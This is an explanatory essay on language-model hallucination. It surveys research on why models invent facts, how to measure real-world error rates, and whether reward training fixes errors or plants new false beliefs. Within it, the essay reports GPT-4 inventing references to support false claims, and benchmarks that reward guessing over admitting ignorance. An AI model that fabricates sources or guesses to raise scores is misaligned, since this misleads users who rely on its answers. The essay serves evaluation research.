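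The argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules, or errors about facts that appear many times. Published articles usually appear in many reference lists and indexes, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references, but models still do. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues asked GPT-4 for references to support false claims. It supplied some about half the time, and a third of the titles it gave were not in the index the researchers searched. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that the best models encode a high share of facts, which also suggests that their errors often have other causes.

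The assumption that there is no prompt also matters, because a model that is asked a question can say that it doesn't know, while a model that has to write a post about lunch must include the lunch. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers, argues that training and benchmarks encourage hallucination by rewarding guesses but not refusals, according to Atmakuru and Goyal's summary. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Under AA-Omniscience's net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

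### Why these errors give no rate for ordinary use

GPT-5.2's average error rate was about 30% in the two ProbeLLM runs compared earlier, but Huang and colleagues report 46% on the same four benchmarks when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions. Neither figure is the chance that GPT-5.2 will answer a user's question wrongly, because each search selected for questions that the model gets wrong.

The overall error rate for real users is the average of the error rates in each subject, weighted by each subject's share of the questions. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions about minor battles wrong, but only one user question in 10,000 is on that subject. Those errors add 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate. If the model gets 1% of medical questions wrong, but one question in ten is medical, those errors add 0.1 points, or 25 times as much. Yet a search could easily find hundreds of errors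 about battles and only a few about medicine.

Estimating how often a model makes errors in ordinary use requires a random sample of the factual questions people ask, in their own words. Tidying the questions would remove typing mistakes, missing context and false assumptions, any of which may cause errors. For example, HALoGEN includes prompts about supposedly famous meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Some models described such meetings in most of their responses, while GPT-4 never did. Questions about only when the two men lived would not reveal this difference.

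The model should also have the same tools and instructions as in normal use, including web search if users have it. With 5,000 questions and a true error rate of 2%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points if people checked the reported errors and enough of the accepted answers. A developer who cares most about a rare but dangerous subject can sample it more heavily, then weight the results by how often users ask about it.

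Ravichander and colleagues ranked 14 models separately on each type of task and found that no single ranking predicted the others well. Results on one subject are a poor guide to results on another, so a small sample of medical questions can't replace a sample of legal ones.

### Whether training can repair the errors

Huang and colleagues also used ProbeLLM's errors to train two models. They mixed questions the models had got wrong with questions the models had got right, so that the models wouldn't lose existing abilities. In training, a model attempted each question eight times. GPT-5.2 judged each answer, and the model received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

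Both models improved on a test set of difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found. Their accuracy rose until about 150 to 200 training examples, levelled off, then fell slightly with larger sets. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger sets contained too many examples of the same narrow failures. If so, a more varied set should keep improving accuracy beyond about 200 examples, but they didn't compare varied and repetitive sets of equal size to test this.

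The test questions came from the same method and five benchmarks as the training questions, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of error. The gains are also weak evidence about hallucination, since many of ProbeLLM's questions involve programming or calculation. Learning to avoid a mistake in one database can help with another, but a model can't work out where Fanny Mendelssohn was born from learning that Clara Schumann was born in Leipzig. For isolated facts like these, training can correct the errors in the examples, improve recall or teach the model to decline to answer, but it can't supply facts that aren't in the examples.

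Training on such questions can also create new errors. When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may contain false statements even if the final answer is right. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces all the text that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorize some of these false statements. They trained six open models on questions about stories and on general trivia, collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers, and turned each statement into a multiple-choice question. The memorization score of a false statement is

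average recall after the model was rewarded for it − recall just before,

where recall means choosing the false statement from among four options.

Recall of false statements about the training questions rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. It rose by 0.17 points for false statements about other questions, so general changes in the models can't explain the effect. Models memorized false statements that they had corrected later in their reasoning almost exactly as much as those they hadn't. They still recalled the false statements after a second round of training, and a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

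The models also became less likely to reject all the options they were given. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", which was the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before.

The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, probably because the training method rewards each attempt relative to the others at the same question, which gives a rare success more weight. With eight attempts, a right answer gets seven times as much weight when it is the only one as when seven are right. Any false statements in that lone right answer get the same extra weight.

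A search for errors collects these hard questions, and Huang and colleagues trained on theirs with the same kind of reward. Their models may therefore have picked up new false beliefs while learning to answer the test questions. Stable benchmark scores wouldn't rule this out, because few benchmark questions would cover those falsehoods. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false statement from a list won't necessarily produce it unprompted, although they also found that the false statements became more probable as text.

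Training a model directly on the correct answers risks making it hallucinate more. Atmakuru and Goyal cite earlier studies in which training on unfamiliar facts had this effect. If the model never learned a fact, it may be safer to let it look the fact up, or to train it to say that it doesn't know. Ravichander and colleagues point out that lookup works only if the source contains the answer. If the model knows the fact but doesn't always recall it, giving it more time to reason may be enough.

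After any repair, asking the old questions again will show only whether those answers have changed. The developer also needs to ask new questions about the same failure modes and search again for errors elsewhere. If the repair involved training with rewards, the developer also needs to check the model's reasoning for false statements.
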